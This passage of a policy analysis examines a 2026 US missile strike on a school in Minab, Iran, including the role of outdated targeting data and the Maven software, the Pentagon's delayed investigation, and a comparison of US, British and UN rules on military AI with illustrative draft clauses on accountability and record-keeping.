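Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, The Jerusalem Post reports. The third stage is a broader review of all the intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out after a notable strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered it. One source told CNN that the review could not take place alongside the independent investigation.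 Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and sent the findings to Central Command in April. CNN's sources said the command then limited access to a few officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the information. If other stale entries remained in the database, the restriction put more civilians in danger. Central Command could have circulated a one-page warning about the database without publishing anything or naming anyone.

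The officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some personnel that they intended to hold it until after November's midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

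Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon to account for the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report on the strike, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days might never begin. A deadline set from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

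The Army gave families an account of how six soldiers died at Port Shuaiba the day after the Minab strike, while the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the deaths at Minab. The Army produced a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages and briefed at least three of the families in November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives found the answers inadequate, and the Army has not published the report. Iran has started legal proceedings over the Minab strike in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iran's Press TV.

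### The strike under the existing rules

The old argument about weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives hardly applies to Minab, because the missiles came from a long distance and checking a newer picture of the target would not have put any American in danger. Planners could reply that a fast, overwhelming attack protected American troops from retaliation. That may justify hitting many targets on the first day, but leaving one doubtful building until the second day would have reduced that protection only slightly.

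Even the lowest casualty threshold would probably not have stopped the strike, because the casualty estimate would have been based on the wrong label. Just Security similarly argues that, in a legal assessment of proportionality, an officer who mistook the school for an unoccupied military facility might have estimated a minimal risk to civilians. A correct entry for the school would have helped even if Central Command had only wanted to hit the base, because the school would then have appeared in the damage estimate for every nearby target.

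The deaths belong in the civilian-harm record, but whether they also count as a mishap is as arguable as in the invented case of the misidentified house. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) covers 2025, so the Minab deaths would belong in the next edition. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen, which is about as many as the Minab strike alone killed.

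The report's tables list the date, place and type of each operation and the numbers of dead and injured. They have no column for the cause, although identifying causes is one purpose of a civilian-harm assessment under Pentagon policy. If the Minab strike is recorded the same way, readers will not be able to tell whether the cause was a database error, a missile that missed, or a lawful strike that killed bystanders.

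The strike might not count as an unintended engagement, since the missiles hit the intended building. Directive 3000.09 also does not cover Maven, so its requirements for realistic testing and for controls that operators understand did not apply to the software central to the planning. Those requirements might have helped, because a good test would have shown whether Maven flagged stale entries and whether its users knew if it did.

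The public does not know who accepted the risk. Programme officials sign to accept the risk that a missile will explode too early or miss, but these missiles apparently worked. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders accepted the risk of old data when they bypassed the warnings, but no public record shows a signature, an estimate of how many entries were wrong or a reason for going ahead. In Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026), a former civilian-protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility that the military was accepting more risk to civilians than before. A written risk acceptance for this operation would allow Congress to check whether it was.

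### What the AI contributed

Most of the failures did not depend on AI. The database was wrong before Maven used it, the correction was in an unconnected system, and people decided to bypass the warnings and leave out the civilian-harm staff. Planners using paper maps and the same database could have attacked the same school.

Officials involved in the inquiry described two ways the software made the error more likely to lead to a strike. Some staff trusted Maven to catch bad data, so they had less reason to check for themselves. Maven also cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff who work faster can approve a longer list, which will contain more outdated entries even if the software has not made any entry less accurate.

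It is less certain that slower planning would have saved the school. The hours of work that Maven replaced included judging how well each target served the operation's aims, which planners could do without checking the building again. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was also high on Central Command's list, so the site might have been on even a much shorter list.

Requiring a human in the loop would not have solved the problem either. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in such a strike. If they all rely on the same wrong label, another approval adds little protection. One of them has to check the label against a source independent of the database.

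### Would a civilian-harm review have caught the error?

A review would probably have raised questions about the site, although the officials told Bloomberg that this was unclear. Mapping the civilian surroundings was part of the reviewers' job, the school operated openly, and anyone could buy images that showed its pitch and playground. One analyst had already noticed the changes in 2019. The reviewers could have noticed them too, without a secret source, if they had checked recent images instead of copying the label from the database.

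The number of targets was the main obstacle. Suppose each of 1,000 targets takes 30 minutes to review, for a total of 500 hours. Working ten hours a day, ten people would finish in five days and one person in 50. The old team could have checked the whole list if the planners had shared it a week before the attack. The one remaining specialist could have checked only a small part of it, and would have had to guess which entries to examine first. Starting with buildings near homes that had entries not updated for years might have led to the school quickly, but the list may not have shown when each entry was last checked.

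So a full team with recent images and a few days' notice would probably have found the school. Even then, commanders might not have removed it from the list, since they had reportedly bypassed other warnings. But those warnings were about old intelligence in general, and a commander would find it harder to dismiss one that named a school and included a picture of its playground.

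## Comparing the new rules and drafting a better one

A picture of the playground could have saved the school at Minab only if somebody had a duty to show it to the commander. In 2026, American officials and legislators wrote several texts that could create such duties, and Britain and the United Nations have their own. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that Donald Trump signed on 5 June, has the most immediate authority.

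### What NSPM-11 changes

The memorandum sets four standards for military AI: reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Controllability comes closest to a duty of safety. The White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and those outcomes could include bystanders' deaths. But the memorandum sets no tolerable error rate and doesn't assign anyone to find out what happened on the ground. The hypothetical loitering munition, with one fatal error in 500 launches, could meet all four standards if the army had specified that rate.

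The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance and with lost or leaked data. As far as the public knows, the Maven software was working normally before the Minab strike, so the definition would cover a crash that wiped the target list but not the strike itself. The memorandum uses the term only in its definitions, so the term's effect depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write.

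Harm to civilians appears only in the memorandum's statement of purpose. The accountability rules instead make commanders responsible for free speech, lawful surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. Civilians abroad have to rely on the memorandum's general reference to applicable laws.

The rule most likely to change behaviour concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the concern about dependence raised by the Anthropic dispute, but it can also keep a dangerous system in use. If a supplier discovers that its latest update labels ambulances as troop carriers, it cannot switch the model off, and it cannot correct the fault until an official agrees. The memorandum does not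 require the supplier to report the fault or the official to respond by a deadline. A drafter could keep the ban and add both requirements.

The exceptions also have uneven time limits. An agency's exception to keep a supplier that repeatedly breaks these policies can last at most a year, but a waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon has no maximum length.

### Supporters' reasons, and Gallego's six questions

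The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises to give troops the most advanced and reliable AI and to ensure its responsible use. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, gave more specific reasons in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which contains their separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that because the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replace, it needs several competing suppliers, its own means of testing and contracts that rule out a "kill switch". He thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. That fairly describes its aims, but the memorandum orders standard test methods and a test range without requiring the testers to be independent of the programme.

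Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy. He supports the emphasis on human accountability and calls an update to Directive 3000.09 common sense, since technology has changed and the public finds the text hard to follow. He has reservations about the people who will apply the memorandum, because accountability works only if they respect Congress and other checks.

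Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that wants at least five seconds for a lethal decision, also welcomed the memorandum. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, pointed to the updated policies and the plans for more technical staff. But the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

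Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing. He asked six questions, here in shortened form:

1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire on American troops by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allies' territory?
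3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
4. What safeguards protect host-nation civilians from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons?
5. Has it briefed allies and partners about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Which civilian-harm staff deal with the risks of these weapons and of decision-support systems?

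The letter treats friendly fire and harm to host-nation civilians as one safety concern, whereas the Pentagon records them separately. It groups them because the same hasty change could cause either, and a host government might close its airspace after either. Even a commander who thinks only about the mission therefore has a reason to care about civilians living near the base.

The reasoning is weaker for people in enemy territory, whose government has no bases to withdraw. Only the sixth question, about civilian-harm staff, bears on Minab's schoolchildren. The fourth question also omits software that recommends targets, although the first includes it. A rule based on the letter should use the first question's list of systems in both places.

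### The missing update

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, apparently without a new public edition. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an edition that it has not released. Members of Congress may know which, because an earlier defence act obliges the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to give its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

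Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with plans for the command to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than its attacker. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention errors or civilians.

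The organisers want the command to have "acquisition and service-like authorities". They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate the available authorities. A command that buys its own drones, trains the crews and is responsible for rapid adoption should not also be the only body that accepts the risk.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into duties that the Pentagon cannot waive. The most detailed attempt is *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

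The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added "ultimate human responsibility", which also appears in the title of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Neither phrase gives an engineer much guidance, but the committee also listed requirements for the systems. Operators must be able to supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The systems must give the people in charge enough data for monitoring, and record the data and logic behind each target selection.

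Parts of the Senate list go further than the directive. Horowitz's example of a future missile that nobody can recall might fail the list if it is read literally, because nobody would have a means to intervene. Congress would need to decide whether it wants that result before air forces build such missiles.

The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Other units could then learn from a near miss like the invented one with the airliner. A case like Minab might still go unrecorded, because software that correctly passes on a wrong database entry has neither failed nor behaved in an unintended way. Adding "wrong or outdated input" to the list would close that gap. Another section's title mentions "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs. If that means showing where and when the evidence for a target originated, it may do more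 to protect schools than either phrase about human judgment.

The Senate text also has gaps. Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use one. They suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, to force Congress to revisit it. That would help with outdated rules, but if Congress were late with its defence bill, a useful duty could lapse by accident.

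The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation.

Neither version was law by early December. The House passed its bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its version. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff nevertheless began merging the texts in September, and describes enactment as likely once negotiators have removed or changed partisan House provisions. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that committee leaders were still working on a compromise after Thanksgiving. Democrats take over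 both chambers in January.

### The British and UN texts

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is an internal directive that ministry staff must follow, not a law passed by Parliament. It covers AI across defence, including programs that only advise, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The first, human-centricity, is respect for everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action. No American text in this comparison names so wide a group. However, "respect" is hard to test, and "dependable" has the same weakness as "reliable", because a weapon can consistently do the wrong thing.

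Governments at the United Nations have been negotiating a "rolling text" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve falls outside that description. The text calls for context-appropriate human judgment and control, with possible limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The negotiators work by consensus and were still revising the text in 2026, so a drafter should check the current wording before borrowing from it.

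| Text | People protected | Events counted | Systems covered | Who accepts risk | What someone must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Troops and Americans' rights; civilians in its purpose only | Degraded performance, data loss | All national security AI | Commanders and agency heads are accountable; nobody signs for a given risk | Exceptions for suppliers |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Anyone the commander did not mean to attack | Unintended engagements | Weapons, but not targeting software | Senior officials, for some autonomous weapons | Reasons for skipping senior review |
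| Senate bill | People whom the law of war protects; people in the US from AI tracking and targeting | Failures, unintended behaviour, near misses | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Existing senior review becomes law | Target-selection data and logic |
| House bill | Left mostly to the Pentagon | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Autonomous and AI-enabled systems | Commanders or operators whom the Pentagon must identify | Incidents, from development onwards |
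| JSP 936 | Personnel, civilians and targets | Unintended bias and harm | AI across defence | More senior people for riskier projects | Risk assessments |
| UN text (2025) | People whom the law of war protects | Mainly suspected violations | Weapons that select and engage by themselves | States and their commanders | Legal reviews of weapons |

The table makes the Senate bill look slightly better than it should, because it compares a proposal with rules that people already have to follow. None of the American texts in the table explicitly counts the deaths of foreign civilians as a safety failure.

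### Five draft clauses

The clauses below are the author's own illustrations and come from no bill or policy. Each takes up one column of the table.

**People protected**

> "Safety" means protection from unintended or avoidable death and injury. It covers friendly personnel and everyone who is not a lawful target, whatever their nationality. Nobody may put a person in greater danger to save equipment unless they state whose lives the equipment protects.

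Commanders will object that equipment keeps people alive. Losing a radar may expose a thousand soldiers. The clause has an exception for this reason, but a determined staff could claim that almost anything protects somebody. The clause also leaves open how much danger soldiers should accept for civilians. A drafter who agrees with Luban could add that no tactic may increase the risk to civilians by more than it reduces the risk to soldiers.

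The loss from holding fire falls on machines. If an armed, uncrewed patrol boat meets ten vessels in a year that might be hostile, and one of them is, holding fire each time loses one $1 million boat and may spare nine fishing crews.

**Events counted**

> A safety event is any death or injury that nobody intended or expected, any attack on a wrongly identified target, or any wrong choice of target that a person or device stopped in time. The managing office totals the events for each software version.

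This could punish careful crews, who will report more events than careless ones because they cancel more mistakes. Their commanders may then learn to report fewer. The managing office should therefore publish the figures by software version and never use them to grade crews. A unit that rejects 90 wrong targets a month would spend 15 hours writing reports, at ten minutes each.

**Systems covered**

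> This rule applies to any software that identifies, ranks or excludes people or objects as possible targets, whether or not a person approves the result and no matter how few people use it.

The last phrase addresses a gap in an existing requirement. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. It would exclude a targeting program with 40 users, even if that program influenced hundreds of strikes.

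Developers will rightly object that testing every update delays improvements. Checking 1,500 images per update at two minutes each takes 50 hours, or about two-thirds of one full-time post if there is an update every fortnight. Meanwhile, the old model keeps making its mistakes. A shorter test for updates that only correct a known fault would reduce the harm from this delay.

**Who accepts risk**

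> Before the armed forces use a system, an official outside the programme buying it signs an acceptance of the expected deaths from using the system and from waiting for it. The acceptance specifies the software version, the place and the degree of human control. It expires after 90 days, or earlier if any of these changes.

An official far from the fighting may know little about it, and a signed estimate can make a guess look like a measurement, so the page should give a range and a source for each figure. Asking for both sides of the comparison has a precedent, since Congress already requires the Pentagon to weigh slower deployment against reduced risk when it sets AI security rules for contractors.

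Waiting for the signature can lead to deaths: about 0.1 for a two-day wait at the invented base abroad, where each month without the interceptor led to 1.6. The rule could let a local commander under attack sign for the first 72 hours. That would prevent most of the deaths caused by the delay, but it would also remove the outside check when people are most likely to make mistakes.

**What someone must record**

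> For each target, the system shows the approving officer the source and date of the evidence. It stores these with the label it gave the target, its confidence in that label, the officer's decision and the time taken. Anyone who finds a fault that could cause a wrong attack reports it within 24 hours, and the managing office answers within another 24 hours.

Officers who know the system times them may leave the window open for a minute without looking at it. The log is therefore a better record of what evidence was on the screen than of whether anyone thought about it, and testers still need to plant errors to measure the latter. An enemy who stole the logs would also learn how the unit chooses targets.

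Storage is cheap, since 3,000 targets a month at 20 megabytes each take up 60 gigabytes. The main expense is staff, because an office that answers within a day, including weekends, needs several trained people.

### A ranking program under the old and new wording

In a hypothetical example, a drone unit uses an AI program that proposes 100 targets a day, in order of importance. A lieutenant approves or rejects each one, and the drones can attack only approved targets. Four of the 100 are wrong. The lieutenant rejects three of them but approves the fourth, a minibus carrying farm workers, and the drones attack it.

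| Check | Rules of 2023 | Senate committee text | Draft clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests of the drones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic tests of the ranking program | Not under the directive | Probably | Yes, after each update |
| Outside approval of the program | No | Unclear | Yes, every 90 days |
| Lieutenant sees the date of the evidence | Not required | Perhaps, as monitoring data | Yes |
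| Count of the three rejected targets | No | If they qualify as near misses | Yes |
| Record of why the program chose the minibus | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the farm workers' deaths | Yes, if staff find the report credible | The same, and perhaps the incident repository | The same, with an engineering inquiry |

After a week, the lieutenant has rejected 21 wrong targets and the drones have hit seven others. Under the 2023 rules, civilian-harm staff may hear about some of the seven, perhaps months later. Under the draft clauses, the managing office also has records of the 21 rejections. If 15 of them were minibuses, engineers could have seen the pattern by the third day.

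Suppose the office pauses the program for three days, and the unit can find only 30 targets a day without it. The pause would cancel about 200 attacks, nearly all on real enemy targets, and some of those enemies would go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Requiring a second person to look at every minibus would cancel far fewer attacks and might prevent most of the errors. The office can choose this remedy only because somebody recorded what the lieutenant rejected.

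### Telling a new duty from a new word

A reader who compares only the wording of the rules would misjudge the following two changes. Both versions of the defence bill would legally rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, but this would not change anyone's work on a targeting program. Moving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive into law would keep the wording the same but remove the Pentagon's power to delete it.

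Several signs are more informative:

- **A named person has a task they can fail.** "Ultimate human responsibility" gives an officer nothing in particular to do. Keeping the data behind each target does.
- **Someone outside the programme can find out.** Congress must hear of a waiver within 30 days, but no comparable duty applies if a service wrongly decides that its weapon needs no review.
- **The answer can be no.** A matrix that only decides who signs has never refused a weapon. An error rate above which nobody may sign could.
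- **Staff and money follow.** The Senate committee would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work on AI, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
- **Exceptions end.** If officials can renew a waiver indefinitely without giving new reasons, the exception has become the rule.
- **An old case comes out differently.** A reader can take the Minab strike, apply the new text line by line, and look for the first person who would have had to open a recent image of the building before the missiles flew.
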